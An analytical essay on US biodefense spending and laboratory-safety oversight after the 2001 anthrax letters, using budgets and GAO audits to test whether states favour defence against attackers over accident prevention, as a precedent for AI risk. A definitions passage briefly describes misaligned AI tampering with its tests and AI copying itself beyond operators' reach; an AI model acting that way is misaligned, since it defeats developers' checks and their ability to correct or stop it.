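# Bioterrorism Defense and Laboratory Accident Oversight as a Precedent for AI Risk Priorities

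## Attacks, accidents and the claim to be tested

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two United States senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In the following years, the federal government spent tens of billions of dollars preparing for biological attacks, while responsibility for preventing accidents in the country's own laboratories remained divided among agencies and prevention depended partly on voluntary guidelines. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this record as a precedent. They argue that states notice enemies more readily than the hazards of their own research, and so will prepare for criminals and hostile powers armed with AI but neglect AI systems that escape their developers' control.

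The anthrax letters fit that reading poorly, because the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory in Maryland, was responsible. By that account, the letters were neither an attack by a foreign enemy nor an accident.

### The letters and their source

The first anthrax letters were postmarked September 18, one week after the September 11 attacks. Letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy followed three weeks later. The four letters that investigators recovered were all dated 09-11-01 and contained slogans that suggested an Islamist author. According to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), some 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and the Postal Service closed two large sorting centers, one until March 2005.

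In the early years investigators did not know whether a state, a terrorist group or a lone individual had sent the letters, but they scrutinized American scientists. By August 2002 their interest in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), was public. Genetic evidence later cleared him. In 2007 the task force traced the spores to a flask labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained at USAMRIID, and then investigated the people who had access to it. Ivins had spent late nights alone in the laboratory just before each mailing and could not explain why. He had also given the FBI questionable samples from the flask. As a motive, the Justice Department cited the anthrax vaccine program to which he had devoted more than 20 years, which was failing before the letters and revived after them. He died of an overdose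 in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no jury weighed the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

The scientific part of that case is weaker than the department made it sound. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, found that the available science alone cannot settle where the spores came from. Spores in the letters shared several mutations with spores in the flask, as one would expect if they descended from them. But the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. If RMR-1029 was the source, the sender had to grow at least one fresh batch from it and purify the result. The committee could not determine how long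 this took (anything from two or three days to several months) or how much skill it required, which bears on the department's argument that very few scientists could have done it. The committee offered no view on Ivins's guilt.

The Justice Department replied that the case had always rested on the whole investigation and that the genetics had supplied leads. Three years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, faulted the FBI in *Anthrax* (2014) for not measuring the statistical uncertainty in its genetic evidence, though it too took no position on who sent the letters.

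Whoever mailed the letters, the anthrax spores in them very probably descended from a laboratory's research stock. They belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. USAMRIID received the strain that year, and laboratories around the world later obtained it. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. The FBI's further conclusion, that the laboratory was American and the sender was Ivins, is less certain. It is the best-supported account, but the National Research Council also noted inconsistent traces of Ames DNA from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program, and asked for a fuller scientific review of them.

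### An outside enemy in policy, an inside suspect in the investigation

People who cite the case often say that the government treated the letters as an outside attack. This is a fair description of its policy but not of its investigation, which had put an American scientist under public suspicion within a year.

Officials made their first decisions with September 11 fresh in mind. Mauroni (2026), then a Pentagon analyst, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* that many suspected al Qaeda and that the Army sent vehicles to test the air around the Pentagon. President George W. Bush created the Office of Homeland Security on October 8, three days after the first death. According to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, the hijackings and the letters were "twin focusing events" that together put counterterrorism and weapons of mass destruction at the top of the national agenda.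 That agenda had led to new laws and institutions long before the FBI identified the flask six years later.

The government did respond to the inside source, however. *Pathogen Security* reports that the Defense Department issued a security directive for its own laboratories because of the investigation's findings, and that the Army then used the directive to build a detailed program that covered USAMRIID. Other laboratories adopted personnel reliability programs, which screen and monitor staff. GAO found in 2009 that nobody had evaluated these programs' cost or effectiveness. According to Lawfare's summary, a court-ordered panel of behavioral experts concluded that Ivins's long history of mental illness should have kept him away from dangerous pathogens.

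The suspected attack led to some measures that also bear on accidents. *Pathogen Security* counts the Army's program among those that tightened safety and the tracking of specimens as well as security. In the anthrax case, whether someone intended the harm is a separate question from whether it came from outside the state's own research. If the FBI is right, Ivins intended harm, as a foreign terrorist would, but he worked inside the state's own research, where a laboratory leak would also begin. His case shows that research meant to defend a country can arm an attacker. It is at best indirect evidence about how governments treat accidents, so an argument about accidents needs most of its support from elsewhere.

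### Terms

In this comparison, biodefense means government preparation against biological attack, such as the anthrax vaccine Ivins worked on. Official usage is broader. The federal health department's preparedness office, ASPR, defines biodefense in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the National Biodefense Strategy to include natural outbreaks and accidents, and lists biosafety among biodefense activities. A budget line labeled "biodefense" may therefore include money for biosafety, which this comparison needs to count separately.

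Biosafety covers the practices, equipment and rules that prevent unintended infection or release, such as filtered ventilation in a tuberculosis laboratory. Biosecurity covers measures against theft, misuse and deliberate release. PBS reported a gap in these measures at USAMRIID, where a review team from Sandia found no rules for moving germ specimens between buildings. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, distinguishes the two fields by intent, separating accidental exposure from deliberate misuse. They overlap in practice, since a good inventory will reveal both stolen and lost vials.

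Laboratories use four biosafety levels to match their precautions to the organism. The examples below are from Resnik, and the precautions are based on both Resnik and the federal description in ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*.

| Level | Agents | Example | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | *Escherichia coli* | Standard laboratory practice, surfaces that are easy to clean |
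| 2 | Moderate risk if inhaled, swallowed or in contact with skin | Influenza virus, HIV | Hand-washing sinks, eye-wash stations, equipment to decontaminate waste |
| 3 | Can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infection | Tuberculosis | Work inside safety cabinets, controlled air flow |
| 4 | High risk of life-threatening infection, without available vaccine or therapy | Ebola virus | Isolated facility, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

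Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called high-containment laboratories. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* sets out the levels, but describes itself as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document". By contrast, registration, background checks and inspection are required for possession of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a federal list that includes anthrax.

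Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The best-known of these made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. A federal advisory board reviewed them in 2011 and 2012 before *Science* and *Nature* published them.

Federal policy also uses a narrower term, "dangerous gain-of-function research", or DGOF research. Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 defined it and required agencies to suspend funding for work that might qualify. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which followed in July 2026 to carry out that order, prohibits federal funding of DGOF research, and its definition has two conditions. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one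 of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. conferring resistance to treatment or prevention, or helping the agent evade detection;
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or its ability to disseminate;
5. altering which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
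7. creating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the work must be capable of causing significant harm to society, such as a surge of patients large enough to impair the health system. An experiment that carries a substantial risk of one of these outcomes and could do harm on that scale is DGOF research even if its purpose is to improve a vaccine, although the policy asks reviewers to weigh medical benefits against the harm. The definition applies whether the concern is a leak or a theft.

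In AI, misuse means that people deliberately use the technology to cause harm, as when a criminal has a language model write malicious code. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests might learn to tamper with the tests. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers its operators cannot reach. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, since operators may notice the problem and switch the system off.

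The argument from biology compares AI misuse to biological attacks and misaligned AI to laboratory accidents. The second comparison is less close than the first. Nobody intends a laboratory leak or the harm a misaligned system causes, but a capable AI system, unlike a virus, might have aims and act against the people trying to contain it.

### The claim in three parts

The priority claim holds that states give threats from adversaries more attention than accidents from their own research, beyond what the risks warrant. As an argument about AI it bundles together three statements:

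1. Governments gave more money and legal authority to defense against biological attack than to the prevention of laboratory accidents.
2. The gap was larger than the difference in risk justified.
3. The same pattern should be expected for AI.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the next, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Budgets, statutes and the powers of agencies can show whether defense against attack received more attention than accident prevention. Congress passed binding rules after the anthrax letters, while the laboratory safety manual was only advisory, which supports the claim. But budgets may leave out much of the spending on biosafety if universities pay for ventilation, training and safety officers out of ordinary research grants. It would also count against the claim if rules on accidents bind laboratories as firmly as rules on theft do. Some accident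 rules are a quarter of a century older than the anthrax letters. Resnik recounts that since 1976 the National Institutes of Health has required the institutions it funds to have committees that oversee recombinant DNA experiments, and those committees must now include at least two members from outside the institution.

The ratio of the two budgets does not show whether the gap was too large. That depends on the probability and severity of each danger, and on how much of it additional spending would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks kill 100 people in an average year and laboratory accidents kill 10. Suppose also that another $100 million would save five lives from attacks, while another $10 million would save five from accidents. The next dollar would then save ten times as many lives if spent on laboratory safety, even though attacks kill ten times as many people. Once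 laboratories have made the cheapest improvements, the comparison may reverse, and a safety budget that is a fraction of the defense budget may be the right size.

Evidence would count against the charge of excess if it showed that attack was by far the graver risk, that further spending on laboratory safety would have achieved little, or that the same money served both purposes. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, maps the steps that lead to a deliberate attack and to a laboratory accident, and finds that some safeguards work on both paths while others work on only one. A stockpiled vaccine protects people from an escaped pathogen as well as from a stolen one, although it does nothing to stop the escape. A fair test should also judge officials' choices by what they could have known at the time. In 2001, five people had died, the sender was unknown, and officials had good reason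 to fear another mailing.

Extending the pattern in the American record to AI requires a reason to think that its cause will operate again. If states respond to enemies because they are enemies, the lesson might carry over. A rival explanation is that states respond to warning shots, harmful events short of the worst case that show a danger to be real, and that in 2001 the warning shot happened to be an attack. Mauroni's account gives this explanation some support. He describes many panels and reports on bioterrorism in the 1990s, and some early federal programs, but says Congress and the executive branch did not care enough to build a robust capability until the letters arrived. Fear of an adversary already existed but had not been enough. If this explanation is right, a conspicuous accident with AI could move governments just as the letters did.

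The inference from biology to AI would also be weaker if regulators in some other countries or industries put accidents first, if early AI laws already dealt with loss of control, or if the pattern in biology did not last. The funding ban of July 2026 bears on the last possibility, because the same government stopped funding a class of its own research on the ground that it was too dangerous to do.

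## What budgets show

Federal spending on biodefense grew many times over after the anthrax letters of 2001. It is harder to establish how much it grew, or how that growth compared with spending on laboratory safety, because the government did not add up its own figures. In *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense complained that the White House budget office still gave Congress no list of the agencies involved in biodefense or of what they spent.

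### Counting the money

Outside analysts at the Center for Biosecurity, later the UPMC Center for Health Security, tallied federal biodefense funding in an annual series first called "Billions for Biodefense". For the tenth article, *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson read agencies' budget documents and questioned officials where the documents were unclear. They counted civilian programs with biodefense as a significant goal, even if it was not the only one. They left out money for pandemic influenza alone, general disaster programs that did not mention biodefense, and equipment useful only to soldiers.

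The biodefense total for fiscal years 2001 to 2014 is $78.8 billion, including the amount requested for 2014. From 2006 to 2013, annual funding stayed between $5.4 billion and $6 billion, except in 2009, when it reached $8.2 billion. The 2009 figure is high partly because it includes $2.2 billion for Project BioShield that Congress had set aside five years earlier, for use through 2013.

The latest usable figure under this definition is the 2014 request of $6.7 billion. The series then widened its subject to "health security", which includes chemical and nuclear threats and pandemic influenza, so the later figures cannot be used to continue the older series. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated $12.9 billion for 2017, of which about 13 percent, or $1.7 billion, was for programs against bioterrorism. *Federal funding for health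 security in FY2019* (Watson, 2018) extended the broader count to the 2019 request.

Estimates of the starting point also differ. Fiscal year 2001 is a fair baseline because it ended on September 30, twelve days after the first letters were postmarked. The Center for Biosecurity's early count put civilian biodefense spending that year at about $414 million, and other writers start from about $700 million. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* gives $1,327 million.

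The figures differ mostly because they cover different spending. The arms control center's figure includes $734 million for the Defense Department, much of it to protect troops, and $175 million for the Postal Service, presumably in response to the letters. Without those two items, its total is $418 million, almost exactly the lowest figure. The $700 million baseline probably includes some of the Defense Department's research, such as the $146 million that its research agency, DARPA, spent on biological warfare defense.

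The growth rate depends heavily on which count one uses. Spending rose about eighteenfold by 2005, to $7.6 billion, by the Center for Biosecurity's count, but about sevenfold, to $9.5 billion, by the arms control center's. Both 2005 figures include roughly $2.5 billion for BioShield.

The same difference in scope explains why the totals differ. The arms control center's update, *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008), gives $57 billion for 2001 to 2009, while Sell and Watson's table gives $49 billion. Defense Department programs account for nearly all of the gap.

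### What the money bought

Sell and Watson's tables show where the larger sums went. The budget lines overlap because BARDA drew some of its money from BioShield's reserve, so adding them together would count that money twice.

| Program | Purpose | FY2001–14, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| NIAID biodefense research | Vaccines, drugs and basic research on infectious disease | 17.2 |
| State and local preparedness | Grants to health departments | 10.3 |
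| Strategic National Stockpile | Medicines and supplies for emergencies | 7.0 |
| Project BioShield | Guaranteed purchases of new countermeasures | 5.8 |
| BARDA | Late-stage development of countermeasures | 2.2 |
| Laboratory construction grants from NIH | Research buildings at outside institutions | 0.9 |
| BioWatch (from FY2007) | Air sampling in cities | 0.7 |

Biodefense spending changed most abruptly at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health. NIAID (2005) reported a biodefense research budget of $42 million in 2001 and $187 million in 2002. By 2006 the budget was $1.6 billion.

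Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 because companies had little reason to develop anthrax or smallpox vaccines, which few customers other than the government want. It set aside $5.6 billion so that companies would have a buyer. The first large contract, $879 million for an anthrax vaccine, failed. The government cancelled it in December 2006 and recovered almost all the money. Later purchases included 20 million doses of smallpox vaccine for $505 million and 200,000 doses of botulism antitoxin for $415 million. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which dates from 2007, pays for the costly stage between laboratory research and a finished product. It also covers pandemic influenza.

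Assessments of the results differ. After the case against Ivins became public, Scientific American reported that the larger budgets had yet to produce significant medical products. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* later credited BioShield with adding 11 new products to the national stockpile, but said the program's success was a matter of debate. The article also put investment in civilian biodefense "research" at about $79 billion. That figure matches Sell and Watson's total, but most of their total was not for research and included spending on stockpiled drugs and grants to health departments.

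BioWatch, which collects air samples in more than 30 metropolitan areas and has laboratories test them for dangerous agents, has fewer defenders. The administration requested no money for a third generation of the system in 2014. In 2018 the Bipartisan Commission cited environmental detection as an example of a field that received millions of dollars a year even when its security value was questionable. It blamed a budget process that often gives more weight to last year's amount than to the threat. If the commission is right, the steady budgets of about $5.5 billion in the late 2000s reflect how worried officials were in 2002 more than how worried they were when they set those budgets.

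The arms control center also counted $1.9 billion in biodefense money spent or requested between 2001 and 2008 to build or improve at least 20 high-containment laboratories, seven of them at biosafety level 4. Preparing for attacks therefore expanded the kind of work in which laboratory accidents happen.

Very little federal biodefense money went to stopping anyone from making or using a biological weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* publicized the arms control center's estimate that prevention received 2 percent of more than $36 billion. In the following year's edition, the share was slightly lower, at $874 million out of $48.3 billion. About nine-tenths of the $874 million went to programs abroad, mainly to secure laboratories and employ weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union. The government spent overwhelmingly on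 coping with an attack after it had begun. A small budget for preventing accidents would not by itself show that officials cared less about accidents than attacks, since they spent little on preventing attacks either.

### How much of it concerned attackers

Sell and Watson divided the programs by purpose. Of the $6.7 billion for 2014, 88 percent was for programs that also had other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for any disaster, and 12 percent was for programs concerned only with deliberate attack, such as BioWatch. Over the full 14 years, the programs with other purposes accounted for 82 percent of the money ($64.9 billion) and those concerned only with attack for 18 percent ($13.9 billion).

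Much of the shared benefit is protection against natural outbreaks. The bioterrorism appropriation of January 2002 helped many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories buy equipment and hire staff, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of those laboratories. The surveillance networks created in those years also tracked ordinary food poisoning.

The 12 or 18 percent, though, probably understates the share of spending that fear of attackers produced. The analysts counted a program's whole budget as mixed if the program served even one purpose beyond biodefense. That category includes NIAID's research program, whose budget would hardly have risen from $42 million to $1.6 billion without the letters. NIAID insisted in 2005 that the biodefense money came on top of its other research and had displaced none of it. The breakdown is good evidence of what the money did but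 weak evidence of why Congress voted for it, which is what the priority claim is about.

Large sums also went to threats that involved no enemy. The arms control center listed nearly $8 billion for pandemic and avian influenza separately from its biodefense total. The Bipartisan Commission noted emergency appropriations of $7.7 billion for H1N1 influenza in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. Congress evidently pays for such threats once an outbreak is under way, which favors the rival explanation that funding follows warning shots. However, none of these outbreaks came from an accident in American research, so they don't show how Congress would respond to one.

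### The missing biosafety budget

No federal document or independent series appears to give total spending on biosafety oversight or on research into how laboratory accidents happen. In Sell and Watson's tables, biosafety is named in a Defense Department budget line, worth $550 million between 2001 and 2009, for the threat-reduction program that worked in other countries.

The nearest domestic figure is for the programs that enforce the select agent rules. The arms control center put them at about $8 million in 2007, with $3 million at the Department of Agriculture and $5 million at CDC. The CDC part is an estimate, because the agency did not publish the amount. The analysts used the same $5 million for every year from 2001 to 2008, so the constant figure is not evidence that oversight stood still while research grew. Sell and Watson include the CDC program in a broader $166 million preparedness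 line, which also pays for disease surveillance, and do not list its amount separately.

Universities may pay for safety out of ordinary research grants, so the lack of a total does not mean the country spent nothing on it. Some of the $1.9 billion for new laboratories also paid for biosafety, since air handling and sealed rooms are a large part of what distinguishes a high-containment building from an ordinary one.

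The gap shows that no official had the job of asking Congress for a laboratory safety budget and defending it. That was still true in February 2026, when *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026), written for a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that no single federal body was responsible for overseeing biological laboratories.

Biodefense had no official total for most of this period either. Congress did not ask for a government-wide analysis until the 2019 appropriations act, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congress Takes Step Forward to Execute Panel Recommendation to Unify Biodefense Budget*. But two groups of outside analysts added up biodefense spending year after year, and apparently nobody did the same for biosafety. This difference is evidence about experts' attention as much as the government's.

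### One ratio, tested

For fiscal year 2007, the arms control center lists $6,222 million for all biodefense and about $8 million for the select agent programs, a ratio of roughly 780 to 1. Closer examination quickly reduces that ratio, so it does not by itself settle the first part of the priority claim.

Most of the money in the larger figure went to programs with several purposes. For programs aimed solely at deliberate attack, Sell and Watson's 2007 figure is $646 million, which makes the ratio about 80 to 1.

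Differences in cost also distort the comparison. BioShield's $505 million order for smallpox vaccine would have funded the select agent programs for 63 years at $8 million a year. Vaccine orders cost more because they require a factory, while an inspection requires a few specialists and their travel. An official who worried equally about attacks and accidents would still have spent far more on the vaccine, so the spending ratio overstates the difference in concern.

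The difference is smaller when only prevention spending is compared. The center's prevention total for 2007 was $122 million. Without the select agent programs it was $114 million, about 14 times what those programs cost. Part of the $114 million paid for making foreign laboratories safer.

The $8 million is also a poor measure of biosafety spending. It includes work against theft, such as controlling who may possess a pathogen, and excludes everything laboratories pay for themselves. If American institutions spent $100 million of federal grant money on laboratory safety in 2007 (an invented figure), the ratio of attack-only spending to safety spending would be 6 to 1.

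These adjustments cut the ratio from the hundreds to perhaps the single digits, and nobody has the data to determine where in that range it belongs. In every version of the calculation that uses real figures, the government spent more on defense against attack than on any identifiable effort to prevent laboratory accidents. Whether the difference was too large depends on the size of the risks, which budgets don't measure.

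### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Recent American policy fits poorly with the claim that states reliably favor defense against attackers. Friedrichs reports that the president's request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut $3.4 billion from $30.3 billion in biodefense funding, and that the administration proposed to cut BARDA by 35 percent. His funding total uses a much broader definition of biodefense than Sell and Watson's. The administration also eliminated the unit that analyzed biological threats for the Director of National Intelligence. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* says that staff cuts left the White House with fewer officials to handle such threats, but that a reorganization is not in itself a sign of weaker preparedness.

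Congress's 2026 appropriations act for the Department of Homeland Security also enacted an administration proposal to abolish the department's Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction, which had received $409 million the year before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, the office's biological support program moved to the emergency management agency FEMA with $84 million. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought some of the transfers sensible but expected the work to lose influence because a civil service coordinator would replace an assistant secretary. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the administration made the proposal in its 2026 budget, but its 2027 request would have kept a distinct office inside the department's cybersecurity agency and continued to fund BioWatch.

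The programs that buy countermeasures fared better. The final 2026 plan from ASPR (2026), the federal preparedness office, allocated slightly more to all three main ones than in 2025, but ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposed to cut them.

| $ million | FY2025 | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
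| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |

About $105 million of the proposed cut at BARDA is salaries moved to another budget line, so the real cut is about 28 percent. The same request would raise a line named "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" from $10 million to $327 million, largely to have more drugs and their ingredients made in American factories. This is another example of a budget line whose name is a poor guide to what it funds.

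These were still proposals in November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee released its health spending bill (KFF, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026). Faust (*The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, 2026) noted that Congress had refused the year before to accept the administration's plan to reorganize and shrink the health department, and expected it to refuse again.

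The cuts weaken the claim that the government reliably puts adversaries first, because the intelligence unit it closed watched for foreign weapons programs. Support was also unsteady before 2025. In the 2014 budget request, grants for state and local preparedness were 30 percent below their 2002 level, and hospital grants were 46 percent below their 2006 level. Watson and Watson expected health security funding to fall by almost $800 million in 2017. These declines fit the warning-shot explanation, which predicts that funding will surge after a frightening event and then slowly erode.

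But the erosion was selective. BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile together received $2.9 billion in 2026, compared with $1.2 billion in the 2014 request, not adjusted for inflation. The COVID-19 pandemic came between those dates, so fear of attack cannot explain the whole increase. The administration was looking for savings in its 2027 request, which would cut BioShield's purchases against weapons by 15 percent but eliminate the main hospital preparedness grants, which serve in any disaster.

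A cut to biodefense would count most against the priority claim if the money had gone to accident prevention instead, and there is no sign of that in these budgets. The budgets also don't include the strongest new restraint on risky research in 2026, the July ban on federal funding of DGOF research, because a ban needs no appropriation.

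## What audits of laboratory safety found

GAO examined the supervision of laboratories in a series of reports between 2007 and 2017. Its auditors found enforceable rules for a limited list of pathogens that Congress wanted to keep from terrorists, and a patchwork of oversight for the rest. These reports are better evidence of how strict the supervision was than its small budgets are, because a safety rule, like a ban, costs the government little.

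### Who oversaw what

The Federal Select Agent Program has the strictest rules. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), Congress laid the basis for it in 1996, after someone in the United States unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The 1996 law required the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer between laboratories, but a laboratory that already held an agent needed no permission to keep it. After September 11 and the anthrax letters, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted access to select agents, and a 2002 bioterrorism act extended the program to also cover possession and use. CDC runs the program with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which handles threats to animals and plants.

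An institution that wants to work with select agents must register and renew every three years. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Inspectors visit before each registration or renewal and may also arrive unannounced. The institution must have a security plan and a biosafety plan, train its staff and keep records. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $500,000, and criminal cases can end in prison. At the end of 2016 the select agent program covered 276 institutions, and in March 2017 its list contained 66 agents and toxins. The program cost about $26.5 million in fiscal year 2016, roughly three times the estimate for 2007.

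The federal biosafety manual covers far more organisms, but it is only advisory. The Select Agent Program gives it some force. According to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), applicants for registration must show that they meet the manual's recommendations for the agents they plan to use. The program's inspectors also draw on the manual for their checklists.

The NIH Guidelines, which require biosafety committees, apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. They bind only institutions that receive NIH money for such research. These institutions must report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days and exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately. NIH's main sanction is to limit or withdraw funding.

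### A laboratory off the list

Suppose that in 2007 a private company opened a level 3 laboratory to test drugs on unmodified tuberculosis bacteria, using only its investors' money. The bacteria were not a select agent, so the company did not have to register, the FBI did not check its staff, and select agent inspectors did not visit. The manual recommended level 3 precautions, but nobody had to confirm that the company took them. The NIH Guidelines did not apply either, and no federal agency needed to know that the laboratory existed. The Labor Department's general worker safety rules and the local building code did apply, but no building code dealt specifically with high-containment laboratories.

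An NIH grant would have made no difference as long as the bacteria remained unmodified. If the company had received a grant and inserted a gene into the bacteria, even one that only made them glow, a biosafety committee would have had to approve the work. If it had stored *Brucella*, a select agent that causes a feverish illness, it would have had to register and undergo FBI checks and inspections, even though *Brucella* rarely spreads from person to person and tuberculosis spreads readily. Supervision depended on whether the germ was on the select agent list, who funded the work and whether it involved genetic engineering, and only loosely on how far an escaped germ could spread.

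GAO's 2007 testimony named both tuberculosis and SARS as contagious diseases that were not on the list. Leaving tuberculosis off was arguably defensible because it already circulates, so an escape would add little to the total harm. The SARS virus, however, had stopped circulating by 2004, and an escape could have restarted an epidemic that was over. It was added to the list in 2012.

### Counting the laboratories, 2007 to 2014

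For its 2007 testimony, GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies with some connection to high-containment laboratories. All 12 said they had no mission to track how many of these laboratories the country had and did not know the number. The auditors counted 15 level 4 laboratories from public sources, compared with five before 2001. They counted sites rather than individual rooms and included some under construction and at least one that was only planned, so fewer than 15 were operating in 2007. The only firm figure for level 3 was the 1,356 laboratories registered to hold select agents, a count that would have excluded the tuberculosis company.

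GAO reasoned that nobody could estimate the laboratories' combined risk without knowing how many there were. Federal officials told the auditors that oversight was fragmented and relied on self-policing.

Laboratories had to report infections with select agents promptly, but a case at Texas A&M University showed that enforcement depended on the laboratory's own candor. In February 2006 a researcher there caught brucellosis after helping with an experiment that turned *Brucella* into a fine mist. She was an expert on tuberculosis, and the protective glasses she wore for that work were too loose to keep *Brucella* out of her eyes. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later, before anyone knew of the accident. Her doctor first diagnosed influenza, and she learned the real cause about two months after the exposure. The university reported the infection only after an advocacy group had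 found out and demanded the university's records. The experts GAO consulted could not tell whether the case was exceptional or one of many.

After further surveys, interviews and site visits, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended that the National Security Advisor name a single body to determine how many laboratories the country needed, how many it had, what risk they posed together and what oversight they required. The same body would develop national standards for building and running the laboratories. This was much less than a new regulator with its own inspectors.

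The White House refused to act on GAO's recommendation for an evaluation. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), the National Security Staff replied that spending resources in this way was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security" and did not explain the decision when GAO asked. The White House science office considered such an evaluation unnecessarily broad and cumbersome. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

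The science office also denied that the number of laboratories had grown or that growth had raised the overall risk. GAO had better evidence on the first point, since registered laboratories had increased from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. On the second, GAO argued that each laboratory has some chance of an accident, so each additional one adds to the chance of an accident somewhere. This is correct if nothing else changes, but a fall of about 9 percent in the average accident rate would have cancelled the effect of the roughly 10 percent growth in laboratories. GAO had no data on accident rates to rule that out. Its experts had suggested in 2007 that new laboratories with less experience were riskier than established ones, while the newest buildings had better equipment. Settling the dispute would have required the kind of evaluation that the White House had declined to order.

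GAO then made milder recommendations to the science office instead, asking it to assess research needs periodically and to "examine the need" for national standards. GAO closed both as implemented within months, after the office reported that it was already doing these things through existing working groups. The second recommendation did not require the office to produce any standards, and there were still none in July 2014. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2014), testimony given after an anthrax lapse at CDC, added that not all laboratories followed the advisory manual.

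### Live anthrax from Dugway and the later audits

In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories, at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax bacteria in samples that should have contained only dead ones. The samples had gone to nearly 200 laboratories worldwide over 12 years. Nobody fell ill, according to agency documents cited in *High-Containment Laboratories*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Denigan-Macauley, 2017).

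Although Dugway was a registered laboratory and anthrax was among the most tightly controlled agents on the list, the inspections were poorly designed to catch this error. Inspectors spent much of their time on inventories of select agents, and the rules stopped applying to a sample once a laboratory had killed the bacteria in it. The Select Agent Program considered laboratories responsible for verifying that the killing had worked. Some experts told GAO that too little attention to such procedures may have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. The error was also a security failure, because recipients who thought the bacteria were dead had no reason to lock them up.

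In January 2017 the program began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for inactivating pathogens. A later GAO review credited the Defense Department with key safety improvements after the Army's own investigation. The Dugway accident is evidence that the system overlooked a basic safety procedure for more than a decade, and that an accident with no casualties could lead to a binding rule.

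GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined the federal government's oversight of its own laboratories. Auditors compared the written policies of eight departments and 15 of their agencies against six elements they considered essential, such as training, incident reporting and inspections. Five departments and nine agencies had incomplete policies, and three departments and five agencies had none. At four departments, senior officials did not routinely receive reports of laboratory incidents.

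GAO made 33 recommendations. The Agriculture Department carried out all five addressed to it. The Defense Department acted on most of its own, but did not arrange for senior department officials to receive regular inspection results from laboratories without select agents. It said that accident reports from these laboratories go no higher than the Army, Navy or Air Force because no department-level office oversees unlisted agents. The department thus separated listed from unlisted agents in the same way that had left the tuberculosis company unsupervised.

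In 2017, for its most thorough audit of the Select Agent Program, GAO convened 18 experts for two days and interviewed representatives of 18 registered laboratories. It found that the program fell short on all five of its criteria: independence, ability to review laboratories, technical expertise, transparency and power to enforce. The interviews were not a representative sample, and GAO's judgment was qualitative. It did not measure how many accidents better oversight would have prevented.

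The agencies accepted all 11 of the resulting recommendations. GAO records that by September 2020 they had a joint training program for inspectors and a scoring system that directed inspections to riskier institutions. But these records can overstate the agencies' progress. In 2009 GAO had asked the program to share lessons from accidents across laboratories, and GAO marked this as implemented on the basis of an anonymous hotline for reporting problems. A hotline collects complaints but doesn't tell other laboratories what went wrong, and GAO had to raise the subject again in 2017.

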